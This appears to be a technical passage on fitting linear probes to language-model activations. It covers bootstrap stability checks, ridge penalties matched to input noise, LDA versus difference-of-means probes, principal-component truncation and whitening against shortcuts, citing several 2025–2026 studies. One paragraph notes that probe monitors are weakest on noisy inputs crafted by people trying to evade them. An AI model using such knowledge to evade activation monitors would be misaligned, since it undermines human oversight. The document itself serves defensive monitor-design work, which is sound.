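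Many different directions can separate a small number of examples, so a probe can be accurate even if its weights are unreliable. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits probes with 2,049 parameters to 32 pairs of examples. To check each probe's direction, it resamples the pairs with replacement 200 times, refits the probe each time, and treats the direction as stable if the refitted directions have an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original.

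This threshold is too lenient. A resample of 32 pairs contains about 64% of the original pairs, so its probe is fitted to much of the same data as the original probe. Even if the activations were pure noise and nearly perpendicular to one another, minimum-norm fits would give the two probes an average cosine of about √0.64 = 0.8.

Comparing probes fitted to separate halves of the data is a better test, because the cosine between them would be near 0 if they had fitted only noise. If the cosine is r, a difference-of-means probe fitted to all the data has a cosine of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the true direction. For r = 0.5, this is 0.82.

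Refitting on half the data or on a bootstrap resample reduces the number of distinct examples, which can push an unpenalised fit onto the peak. At d = 4,096, this happens with half of 8,192 examples, or with a resample of about 6,500, of which about 4,100 are distinct. The refits then look much less stable than the original probe is.

Resampling should cover both classes. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied classifiers that separate examples of a concept from random examples. In image, tabular, text and multimodal data, the variance of the classifiers' weights fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Difference-of-means probes had the lowest variance for a given amount of computation. But the concept examples stayed fixed, so this variance omits the uncertainty from having few of them. With 50 concept examples,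 300 random ones and equal covariances, the random examples contribute only 14% of the variance of a difference-of-means probe.

Changing the random seed can't replace resampling the data. If the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, every seed gives the same weights, however few examples there are. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports probe accuracy over three training seeds for seven models. One model scored 0.625 with all three seeds, while another ranged from 0.479 to 0.625. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 examples. If so, the first model's accuracy has a standard error of 0.07, even though it didn't vary across seeds.

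Each held-out example's score should vary little across refits compared with its margin, once each refit is rescaled so that its class means are 1 apart. With uncorrelated features and d′ = 2, scores from the true w have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. Sampling errors in the weights add a spread of about 0.24 at n = 41,000 and 1.5 at n = 5,000.

Even when a probe's weights are stable, a statistic computed from them can vary between fits. Wenkmann and Garreau also measured the share of inputs for which moving along the concept direction raises a class's score. In most settings, the variance of this share stopped falling as N grew, which they attribute largely to inputs near the boundary between a positive and a negative effect. Averaging the share over several independent fits reduced its variance.

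The comparison should also include held-out activations with the expected disturbance added, since refits that agree on clean activations may disagree on noisy ones.

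## Choosing the penalty for the noise expected

Even a probe fitted to unlimited clean data can put large weights on directions where noise will exceed the signal when the probe is used. A ridge penalty limits these weights, and the best penalty strength depends on how much noise the inputs will contain.

### From LDA to the difference of means

Let δ be the difference between the two class means and Σ_W the covariance within a class. The probes

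w = (Σ_W + αI)⁻¹δ

form a family with one adjustable number, the penalty α. At α = 0 this is the LDA probe, which has the largest possible separation d′ on clean activations if Σ_W is known exactly. As α grows, αI outweighs Σ_W and w approaches δ/α, which has the direction of the difference of means.

Along the i-th axis of Σ_W, where the within-class variance is λᵢ and the class means differ by δᵢ, the weight is

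δᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

When λᵢ is much larger than α, the penalized weight is nearly the LDA weight. When λᵢ is much smaller than α, the penalized weight is nearly δᵢ/α, however small λᵢ gets. The penalty therefore mainly affects the low-variance axes, where LDA weights are largest.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that this family is a form of regularised discriminant analysis, an older statistical method that mixes the estimated covariance with a spherical one of the same total variance. The two covariances get equal weight when α equals the average within-class variance per dimension, tr(Σ_W)/d. This average is a convenient unit for α because the scale of activations differs widely between models. In the layers they used, it was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so a penalty of 1 would be heavy for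 the Llama model and negligible for the Gemma model.

With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ_W has no inverse. As α shrinks to zero, the probe then approaches the part of δ outside the span of the sample's within-class variation, not the true LDA probe. This probe gives every training example of a class the same score, but only because it relies entirely on directions that have no within-class variation in such a small sample.

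### The best penalty for isotropic noise

Isotropic noise of variance σ² at use changes the within-class covariance from Σ_W to A = Σ_W + σ²I and leaves δ unchanged. The separation of a readout w is then given by

d′² = (w·δ)² / (wᵀAw)

Writing u = A^(1/2)w turns this into

d′ = u·(A^(−1/2)δ) / ‖u‖

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖A^(−1/2)δ‖, and it reaches that value when u points along A^(−1/2)δ. The best readout is therefore

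w = (Σ_W + σ²I)⁻¹δ

which is the member of the family with α = σ². Its separation is √(δᵀ(Σ_W + σ²I)⁻¹δ).

This argument uses only means and covariances. If the classes are also Gaussian with a shared covariance, no other score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC in the noiseless case, as Sadeghi and Becker note. Adding Gaussian noise keeps the classes Gaussian with a shared covariance, so the same holds for the noisy activations with α = σ².

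For noise with any other covariance Σ_η, the same derivation gives (Σ_W + Σ_η)⁻¹δ, and there may be no optimal value of α. If Σ_η is proportional to Σ_W, plain LDA remains the best probe however strong the noise is.

### A reversal in two dimensions

Suppose the class means differ by δ = (1, 0.3) and the within-class variances are 1 and 0.01:

Σ_W = diag(1, 0.01)

The second coordinate accounts for 8% of the squared distance between the means, but its standard deviation is 0.1, so the means are 3 standard deviations apart along it. The LDA weights are (1, 30) and the difference-of-means weights are (1, 0.3). The table gives d′ for several penalties and noise levels.

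| Penalty α | Clean | Noise variance 0.01 | Noise variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | 3.16 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 3.05 | 2.34 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 2.28 | 2.06 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| Very large (difference of means) | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.97 |

LDA separates the classes almost three times as well as the difference of means on clean activations, but less well when noise with a variance of 0.25 is added. The LDA weight of 30 on the second coordinate multiplies the noise there, so the score variance rises from 10 to 235 while the distance between the mean scores stays at 10. The AUROC of LDA falls from 0.99 to 0.68, while that of the difference of means falls from 0.78 to 0.75.

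The order of the probes at the two ends of the family reverses at a noise variance of about 0.09, where both have a separation of 1.04. The matched penalty achieves 1.34 at that variance, which is nearly 30% higher. Comparing only the two ends would therefore wrongly suggest that the choice of penalty doesn't matter at this noise level.

The penalty doesn't have to be exact. At a noise variance of 0.25, halving the matched penalty lowers d′ from 1.07 to 1.03, and doubling it lowers d′ to 1.05.

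### What robustness costs

Most of the loss in the example is unavoidable. Noise of variance 0.25 destroys most of the information in the second coordinate, so the best possible separation falls from 3.16 to 1.07. The penalty can raise the separation only from 0.65 to 1.07.

That recovery lowers accuracy on clean activations, where the matched probe's separation is 1.42, or 45% of LDA's. A penalty of 0.05 is a compromise that keeps 72% of the best clean separation and 83% of the best noisy separation.

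If the noise affects only some inputs, setting the penalty to the average noise variance gives the best overall d′. For example, if one input in ten has noise of variance 0.25, the average is 0.025. That penalty gives a d′ of 1.88 over all inputs, compared with 1.75 for LDA and 1.37 for a penalty of 0.25. But on the noisy inputs alone, its d′ is only 0.79. This penalty is therefore a poor choice for a monitor if the noisy inputs come from people trying to evade it, because those inputs matter most. When only some inputs are noisy, the scores are also no longer normally distributed, so d′ is a rougher guide to error rates.

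With small samples, robustness may cost much less than the example suggests, because the probe needs a large penalty anyway. Sadeghi and Becker measured AUROC along the family for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They had fewer examples than dimensions and tested 13 penalties, from a thousandth of the average within-class variance to a thousand times it. On held-out clean activations, AUROC peaked at or near a penalty equal to that average, at 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference of means. (The best directions for steering the models had larger penalties.)

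A penalty of that size also matches isotropic noise whose total variance equals that of the within-class variation. Most accidental disturbances should be far smaller, so a probe whose penalty was chosen by validation on a small clean sample may need little or no extra penalty for noise. This protection weakens as the sample grows, because the best penalty on clean data falls.

### How far apart the two ends can be

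Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, compare the LDA and difference-of-means directions using the condition number κ of Σ_W, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. They prove that

cosine of the angle between them ≥ 1/κ

and that the two directions coincide only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ_W. Adding α to every eigenvalue lowers the condition number, so it brings the penalised LDA direction closer to δ.

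The bound is loose. Kantorovich's inequality gives the largest possible angle exactly:

cosine ≥ 2√κ/(1 + κ)

In the example, κ is 100. The first bound allows an angle of up to 89.4° and the second up to 78.6°, while the actual angle is 71.4°. With α = 0.25, κ falls to 4.8. The second bound then allows an angle of up to 41°, and the actual angle is 39°.

For real activations, neither bound guarantees much without a penalty, because κ is very large, or infinite when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker report that the directions near the LDA end of their family have cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with δ, or angles of about 63° to 76°.

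A large angle doesn't by itself mean that one probe is much worse. But the same expression, 2√κ/(1 + κ), is also a lower bound on the separation of the difference-of-means probe as a share of the best possible separation. With isotropic noise at use, the relevant condition number is

κ = (λ_max + σ²)/(λ_min + σ²)

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ_W. If σ² is at least as large as λ_max, κ is at most 2 and the difference-of-means probe achieves at least 94% of the best d′. In that case there is little reason to estimate a covariance at all. At lower noise levels, the guarantee is weaker. In the example with σ² = 0.25, the bound is 76% and the actual share is 90%.

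### Adding noise during training

Adding independent noise of variance σ² to the training activations leaves the class means unchanged on average and adds σ²I to the within-class covariance. LDA fitted to many noisy copies of each example therefore approaches the probe with α = σ².

The connection is also exact for least squares. For one example with label y, averaging the squared error over the noise gives

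E[(y − w·(x + η))²] = (y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖²

so training with noise minimises the ordinary squared error plus a ridge penalty. If the fit includes an intercept, ridge regression on the class labels also gives the same direction as the family above. It uses the covariance of all the activations instead of Σ_W, but the two differ only by a multiple of δδᵀ, which changes the length of the solution but not its direction. Software that adds up the squared errors over n examples, instead of averaging them, needs a penalty of nσ².

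For logistic regression, the equivalence is only approximate. If the noise changes the scores by small amounts, it adds about

½σ²‖w‖² × (average of p(1 − p))

to the average loss, where p is the predicted probability of the positive class. The software package scikit-learn sets the penalty through a parameter C, with smaller values meaning a stronger penalty. The matching value is

C = 1/(nσ² × average of p(1 − p))

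For example, with 5,000 examples, σ² = 0.1 and an average p(1 − p) of 0.1, C should be about 0.02. The default of 1 would match a noise variance of only 0.002. Because p depends on the fit, this formula gives only a starting point. It is least reliable when the training classes are perfectly separable, since an almost unpenalised fit then makes p(1 − p) close to zero.

For isotropic noise, a penalty is simpler than training on noisy copies and adds no randomness. Noisy copies are more useful when the real disturbance has a complicated covariance, because LDA trained on copies with recorded disturbances added approaches (Σ_W + Σ_η)⁻¹δ without a separate estimate of Σ_η. One copy per example may not be enough, since a probe with more dimensions than examples can fit that particular draw of the noise.

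If the training activations already contain the noise expected at use, their covariance includes it, so no further penalty is needed to account for it. Adding σ² again has the same effect as doubling the penalty, which in the example lowers d′ only from 1.07 to 1.05.

### Noise that no readout can remove

Noise can also move activations along δ itself. Let η = bδ, where b is a random number with mean zero and variance ν. This noise moves an activation towards or away from the other class, just as a real change in the property would.

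The noise changes a score by b(w·δ), so it adds a variance of ν(w·δ)². Reducing the response to the noise also reduces the distance between the class means in the same proportion. If d′₀ is the separation without this noise, then for every readout with w·δ ≠ 0,

1/d′² = 1/d′₀² + ν

No readout can therefore have a separation above 1/√ν, which is 2 when ν = 0.25. In the two-dimensional example, the separation falls from 3.16 to 1.69 for LDA and from 1.09 to 0.96 for the difference of means. The order of the probes stays the same, so this noise gives no reason to change α.

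Neuroscientists call correlations of this kind information-limiting. When noise shifts a population of neurons' activity in the same direction as a stimulus does, it limits how accurately the population can signal that stimulus, and adding more neurons can't overcome the limit. Likewise, reading more coordinates of an activation doesn't help a probe if they all share the same b. A nonlinear classifier doesn't help either if the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, because the best classifier is then linear.

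This noise can be hard to see in individual coordinates. Suppose an activation has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a within-class variance of 1 and class means 0.2 apart. The separation is 0.2 × √4,096 = 12.8. Noise along δ with ν = 0.25 increases the variance of each coordinate by only 1% and gives each pair of coordinates a correlation of about 0.01, but it raises the variance along δ from 1 to 42, which reduces the separation to 1.98. Anyone measuring a disturbance should therefore measure its variance along δ as well as its average variance over coordinates.

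Averaging scores can help if the values of b are independent. For example, averaging the scores of four tokens with independent noise reduces ν to a quarter and doubles the limit on d′. If the disturbance enters the model at a late layer, a probe on an earlier layer avoids it.

### Dropping low-variance directions instead

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axes of a cloud of activations and orders them by variance. Another way to prevent large weights on low-variance axes is to fit the probe to only the first K components. For instance, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies its LDA correction within the top 200 components of 2,304-dimensional activations.

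A ridge penalty multiplies the LDA weight on each axis by λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), which falls gradually as the variance λᵢ falls. Dropping components multiplies the weight by 0 on the dropped axes and 1 on the rest. Under isotropic noise, the matched ridge penalty gives the best linear readout, so no truncation can do better.

In the two-dimensional example, dropping the second coordinate gives a separation of 0.89 at a noise variance of 0.25. This is better than the 0.65 from LDA weights on both coordinates, but worse than the 0.97 from the difference of means and the 1.07 from the matched penalty. The second coordinate is therefore still useful under noise, provided its weight is small.

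Truncation is also risky on clean data if one judges the lost signal by the distance between the class means. The second coordinate accounts for 8% of the squared distance but 90% of d′². The relevant measure of the signal lost by dropping coordinate i is δᵢ²/λᵢ, or δᵢ²/(λᵢ + σ²) if the inputs are noisy when the probe is used.

*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) uses a different score to select directions. It defends image classifiers against adversarial inputs by projecting the final layer's weights onto selected eigenvectors of the feature covariance. It ranks each eigenvector uᵢ by λᵢ(β·uᵢ)², where β is the weight vector for a class, and reports consistent gains in robustness on four image datasets. This score measures how much each axis contributes to the classifier's output, not how much isotropic noise enters through that axis, which is σ²(β·uᵢ)². It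 is therefore a poor guide for probes like the LDA probe in the example. With two equally common classes, the low-variance axis scores 25 and the high-variance axis 10, so the method would keep the axis that lets in nearly all the noise.

#### Truncation under wrong labels

The clearest experiment comparing truncation with a penalty used wrong training labels, not input noise. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on features from three image-recognition networks, using 5,000 images from ten classes. They replaced 20% or 40% of the training labels with wrong ones, varied the number of principal components, and tested the probes on clean images with correct labels.

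The largest gain came from the network EfficientNet-B0 when 40% of the labels were wrong. A probe on all 1,280 components with the default penalty classified 49% of the test images correctly, while the best truncation, at about 60 components, reached 85%. This 36-point gain brought accuracy within 4 points of the result with correct labels. Random projections to fewer dimensions gained 27 points, so a large part of the improvement came from having fewer weights to fit rather than from choosing high-variance directions.

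With correct labels, truncation gave no meaningful gain for any of the three networks, although the first 40 components contained at least 98.5% of the squared distance between the class means. The gain also depended on the task. On a dataset with 100 classes, using all components was still best with 20% of labels wrong, and truncation gained only 1.7 points with 40% wrong.

The default probe was a weak baseline. Wang and Zhang then set aside 1,000 correctly labeled images to choose the penalty and the number of components. The table shows the test accuracy when 40% of the labels are wrong.

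| Network | All components, default penalty | Truncated, both settings tuned | All components, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 58.2% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 50.2% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

The tuned penalty without truncation won all six comparisons, three at each noise level, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. Most of truncation's apparent benefit therefore came from correcting for a penalty that was too weak. Wang and Zhang recommend using truncation to diagnose overfitting and an ordinary tuned penalty to train the probe.

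These results don't show which method is better under input noise, because the test features were clean. The two problems also need different penalties. For least squares, if the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the best penalty for label noise of variance s² is

α = s²d/(n‖w‖²)

which halves when n doubles. The penalty for noise at use is σ² regardless of n. A large, accurately labelled training set therefore removes the first reason for a penalty but not the second.

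### Comparing three probes on clean activations

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared difference-of-means, LDA and logistic-regression probes on 17 concepts, such as deception, urgency and negation, in each of six language models (102 combinations). Each probe had 400 training examples in 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions and 100 held-out examples. The examples came in pairs of similar sentences, one expressing the concept and one not. Both sentences in a pair were on the same side of the split, so that a probe could not score well on a held-out sentence by having trained on its near-copy.

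| Probe | Mean held-out AUROC | Mean gain over difference of means, 54 easy cases | Mean gain, 22 hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.965 | – | – |
| LDA | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Logistic regression | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.119 |

The easy cases are those where the difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99, and the hard cases are those where its AUROC was below 0.95. The hard cases were concentrated in the concepts of deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. The difference-of-means probe therefore lost almost no AUROC on clean data for most combinations, but it lost a lot for a minority.

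The near-perfect scores make finer comparisons unreliable. Logistic regression had an AUROC of exactly 1 in 67% of the combinations. Henry also notes that the two stronger probes had enough dimensions to fit their training labels perfectly, and that the exact sample of sentences can't be recovered.

Sadeghi and Becker found a much larger disadvantage for the difference of means, possibly because their texts varied more in topic. Answers to unrelated questions differ in many ways besides truthfulness, and LDA, unlike the difference of means, can reduce its response to such variation.

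Neither study added noise to the activations, so neither shows which probe is most robust to it. With known means and covariance, LDA can improve on the difference of means only by shifting weight from high-variance axes to low-variance ones. Henry's 22 hard cases may therefore be where LDA helps most on clean data and where isotropic noise would hurt it most. They would be good cases for testing a range of penalties.

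### Setting the penalty

The following procedure uses the theory to find a starting value and real disturbances to make the final choice.

1. **Measure the noise.** Record activations for the same inputs with and without the disturbance. Subtract the average difference, then divide the mean squared length of the remaining differences by d to get σ². For example, if the mean squared length is 410 and d is 4,096, σ² is 0.1. If both recordings contain independent noise of the same size, halve the result.

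2. **Check its shape.** Compare σ² with the noise variance along δ and along the low-variance axes of Σ_W. A few hundred recordings are enough, since 200 give the variance along a chosen direction to within about 10%. This check matters because the average can mislead badly. In the two-dimensional example, noise of variance 0.5 along the first axis and none along the second also averages 0.25. A penalty of 0.25 then gives a separation of 1.16, while LDA gives 3.09. The rounding noise that Khatri measured was strongest along the axes where the data vary most, so for noise of that kind the average probably overstates the penalty.

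3. **Choose a starting penalty.** First find the penalty that works best on clean validation data, which allows for sampling errors, and add σ² to it. The sum is a rule of thumb, not an optimum. If the training activations already contain the noise, leave out σ². The penalty must apply to the raw activations, because standardising or whitening them first changes which directions it restricts.

4. **Fit a range of penalties.** Steps of about a factor of three, from a hundredth to a hundred times the starting value, should be enough, since d′ changes slowly near its peak. Include the difference of means as the end of the range. *RAPTOR* (2026) similarly tunes the penalty of a logistic-regression probe on validation data, to make the probe's direction more stable.

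5. **Validate on noisy activations.** Add recorded disturbances to held-out activations, or process the held-out inputs under the disturbed conditions. Use disturbances that played no part in the fit. Compare the probes by the measure that matters in use, such as the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, with the threshold set on data that contain the expected mixture of clean and noisy inputs.

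6. **Compare the clean and noisy results for each penalty.** If two penalties perform about equally under noise, the smaller one usually separates clean activations better. If every penalty performs badly under noise, calculate √(δᵀ(Σ_W + Σ_η)⁻¹δ), using covariances from enough data to be reliable. This is the best separation that any linear probe can achieve. If it is also low, changing the penalty can't solve the problem, and the remaining options are to reduce the disturbance, average several measurements or read a different layer.

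## Whitening activations before fitting

A ridge penalty limits the length of the weight vector in the coordinates the probe uses. Whitening the activations changes those coordinates, which changes the directions the penalty restricts most. This can stop a probe from relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. It can also make the probe more sensitive to noise.

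To whiten activations, subtract their mean, take the coordinate along each eigenvector uⱼ of Σ, and divide it by its standard deviation:

zⱼ = (uⱼ·x)/√λⱼ

A readout w of the centred activations corresponds to a readout v of the whitened ones, with vⱼ = √λⱼ(uⱼ·w), and both give the same scores. A linear probe can therefore have the same boundaries with or without whitening, but whitening can change which one the fit selects. It has no effect on LDA, but it turns the difference-of-means probe into the LDA probe. Whitening also has no effect on unpenalised logistic regression if the classes overlap, the examples span every dimension and training runs to the optimum.

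### Why logistic regression finds the largest margin

With fewer training examples than dimensions, there is almost always a readout that classifies every example correctly. Logistic regression then has no finite optimum, because doubling that readout's weights always lowers the loss. If training continues, the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction gradient descent approaches. Write the labels as y = 1 and y = −1, so that yw·x is positive for a correctly classified example. When this number is large, the example's pull on the weights is proportional to about e^(−yw·x). If two examples have values of 10 and 12, the first pulls about 7 times as hard as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the values are 20 and 24 and the ratio is 55. The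 examples closest to the boundary increasingly determine the updates, and the direction approaches the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢw·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example

This is the max-margin probe. Its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples, at a distance of 1/‖w‖.

The remaining error in the probe's direction shrinks slowly, as 1/log t after t steps, so halving the error left after a thousand steps takes a million steps in total. A ridge penalty that shrinks to zero leads to the same probe, but a fixed penalty generally doesn't, and other optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different one.

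### The preference for high-variance directions

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite the max-margin objective in whitened coordinates. Since uⱼ·w = vⱼ/√λⱼ,

‖w‖² = v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

Each whitened coordinate has variance 1, so vⱼ² is the variance that axis j contributes to the score. The objective penalises the sum of these contributions, each weighted by 1/λⱼ. With eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, the penalty per unit of variance is 19 times as large for the short axis as for the long one. The max-margin probe therefore favours high-variance axes, even when a low-variance axis separates the classes more reliably. A fixed ridge penalty has the same effect, because it adds a multiple of the same sum to the loss.

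After whitening, the fit instead minimises v₁² + v₂² + …, which weights every axis equally. This sum equals wᵀΣw, the variance of the score.

Standardising each coordinate separately doesn't whiten the activations, because it leaves the correlations in place. If two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, their covariance matrix still has eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1.

### A synthetic shortcut

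Holstege and colleagues test the idea on data with one core feature, one shortcut and many coordinates of pure noise. The core feature is the label y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The shortcut is equally precise but five times as large, and its sign agrees with the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples and 50% of the test examples. The q noise coordinates have a total variance of 400.

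Without whitening, logistic regression uses the shortcut for most examples and memorises the exceptions through their noise coordinates. Each example's noise vector has length about 20 and is nearly perpendicular to the others when q is large, so small weights along it can fit that example with little effect on the rest. An approximate calculation for q much larger than 1,000 gives a max-margin probe in which the core feature moves the score by ±0.48 and the shortcut by ±0.41, so the two almost cancel when they disagree on a new example.

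Theorem 1 of the paper shows that when n and q are both large and q exceeds n, the weights that a max-margin probe fitted to whitened data puts on the core feature and the shortcut approach those that least squares would give with unlimited data. The probe therefore weights the two features by how reliably they predict the label. The scale of the shortcut no longer matters, because making it ten times larger makes its weight ten times smaller. With the numbers above, the core feature moves the score by ±0.97 and the shortcut by ±0.02.

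In the simulations, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy when q was below n, including on examples where the shortcut was wrong. When q was larger, accuracy fell but stayed well above the unwhitened probe's.

### Benchmarks with known shortcuts

The paper also tests whitening on three standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is negation words.

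Holstege and colleagues fitted penalised logistic regression to the last layer of a network already trained on each task. They chose the penalty without using information about the shortcut. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and shortcut.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation. It was also significantly better than both on CelebA, but not significantly different from either on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need them to do the task properly.

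The Waterbirds result is hard to explain by variance alone. Standardisation also moved the probe away from high-variance axes, though less than whitening did, yet it lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. Moving weight to lower-variance axes is therefore not enough to make a probe robust to shortcuts.

Whitening added much less to methods already designed to resist shortcuts:

- Deep Feature Reweighting fits the probe to a sample in which every group is equally common. Whitening improved its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.
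- Automatic Feature Reweighting gives more weight to examples that the original network classifies badly. The pattern was the same.
- NeuronTune drops coordinates that tend to be large when the network makes mistakes. Whitening gave no significant gain over no preprocessing on any dataset, and reduced worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

Someone who already has enough examples in every group therefore has less reason to whiten.

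### The cost under input noise

The sum that whitening removes from the objective, ‖w‖², also determines how much isotropic noise reaches the score:

σ²‖w‖² = σ²(v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …)

Favoring high-variance axes therefore also favors low noise. The max-margin probe is by definition the shortest readout that gives every training example a value of at least 1. A whitened probe scaled to meet the same condition can't be shorter, so its boundary can't be further from the nearest training example than the max-margin probe's boundary is.

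Holstege and colleagues measured wᵀΣw/‖w‖², which is large when a probe relies on high-variance axes. For isotropic input noise of variance σ², dividing σ² by this number gives the noise variance as a share of the score's variance. The measure fell sharply after whitening, so the same noise must make up a larger share in probes fitted to whitened activations, although the experiments didn't add noise.

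For example, suppose the core feature is 0.3y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The shortcut is ten times as large, has a standard deviation of 0.3 around each of its two values, and agrees with the label in 90% of cases. The next table compares three probes fitted on unlimited clean data and tested with and without isotropic input noise (σ = 0.3). "Conflicts" are examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label.

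| Probe | Clean, all | Clean, conflicts | Noisy, all | Noisy, conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means after whitening (LDA) | 99.9% | 99% | 87% | 76% |
| Penalty matched to the noise, α = σ² | 90% | 0% | 91% | 11% |
| Difference of means | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

Noise lowers the whitened probe's overall accuracy by 13 points, to below that of both other probes, though it remains far better on conflicts. The matched penalty gives the best separation under noise, but it does so by relying on the shortcut again, which is large enough to remain detectable. Choosing a penalty by overall accuracy on noisy validation data would therefore undo the benefit of whitening, and the accuracy score would not reveal it.

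Rebalancing the training data avoids the choice. If the shortcut agrees with the label in only half the training examples, the class means don't differ along it, and the probe uses the core feature alone whatever the penalty. Under noise, this probe is 83% accurate, both on examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label and on the rest.

Whitening has no disadvantage under noise whose covariance is proportional to that of the activations.

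No experiment seems to have tested whitened and unwhitened probes on both a shortcut and isotropic input noise. Yoshida and Nitanda (2025) came closest in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, where they multiplied the gradient by a power p of the data covariance. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent, and p = −1 is equivalent to whitening. Small networks trained on 200 examples overfitted less with higher p when the label depended on the one high-variance direction, and less with lower p when it depended on the one low-variance direction. But this test had noise in the labels, not the inputs. Another test added Gaussian noise to images of digits, but it compared optimisers for training networks, not probes.

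### When covariance correction fails to find the core feature

Even without input noise, correcting for the covariance doesn't always reduce reliance on a shortcut. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared LDA with unpenalised logistic regression on data much like Holstege and colleagues' synthetic model. The shortcut again agreed with the label in 90% of examples, but it took exactly one of two values, with no scatter around them.

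When the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15 within each class, LDA and logistic regression were about equally accurate on data like the training data. LDA was just as accurate when the shortcut was wrong, and it put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the standard deviation was 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both on ordinary data and on examples where the shortcut was wrong.

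The formula for LDA explains part of this reversal. With unlimited data, the shortcut's effect on the LDA score, relative to that of the core feature, is

ρs²/(1 − ρ²)

where s is the standard deviation of the core feature within a class and ρ is the correlation between shortcut and label, here 0.8. The ratio is 0.05 for s = 0.15 and 0.8 for s = 0.6. LDA gives weight to whatever predicts the label consistently, and a noisy core feature can be less consistent than a shortcut that is right 90% of the time.

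The comparison also depended on the size of the shortcut and the amount of noise in the other coordinates. With 32 training examples in 1,024 dimensions, when those coordinates were very noisy, LDA tended to do better both on ordinary data and on data where the shortcut failed, because logistic regression used the noisy coordinates to memorise examples. When they contained little noise, logistic regression did better on both. In between, there was a region where logistic regression did better on ordinary data and LDA did better when the shortcut failed.

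### Does whitening discard useful information?

Earlier work found that whitening can harm generalisation. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) proved in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that a network with a fully connected first layer, whose initial weights favour no direction, can learn about its inputs only through their inner products with one another. If there are no more examples than dimensions, whitening makes the examples equally long and mutually perpendicular, so their inner products contain no information about which examples are similar. If the whitening also includes the test examples, the network can do no better than chance on them.

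With more examples than dimensions, a linear least-squares fit has the same optimum with or without whitening, so whitening hurts only if training stops early. When training starts from zero, the weight on an axis with variance λ reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of its final value by time t. At t = 1, this is 85% for a variance of 1.9 and 10% for a variance of 0.1. Early stopping therefore works like a ridge penalty, keeping weights on low-variance axes small. After whitening, every axis has variance 1, so all the weights reach 63% at t = 1, and the fit learns signal on the originally high-variance axes no faster than noise on the low-variance ones.

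In experiments on small photographs in ten categories, linear models trained on whitened data always reached a lower best test accuracy than those trained on the original data. For small fully connected networks, a 20-point gap remained even with ten times as many examples as dimensions.

Holstege and colleagues reply that the discarded information makes a probe favour high-variance features. The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Wadia and colleagues used test data from the same distribution as the training data, where high-variance features remain useful, while Holstege and colleagues looked at the groups for which a shortcut fails.

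Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, found that whitening can help even without a change of distribution. For least squares with more dimensions than examples, they calculated the error exactly and proved that whitening with the true covariance minimises the part of the error caused by label noise. Whitening also helps when the signal lies along low-variance axes. It hurts when the labels are clean and the signal is spread evenly over the axes or lies along high-variance axes. The advantage requires the true covariance, because whitening with the sample covariance gives the same minimum-norm least-squares fit as not whitening.

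### Whitening with a poor covariance estimate

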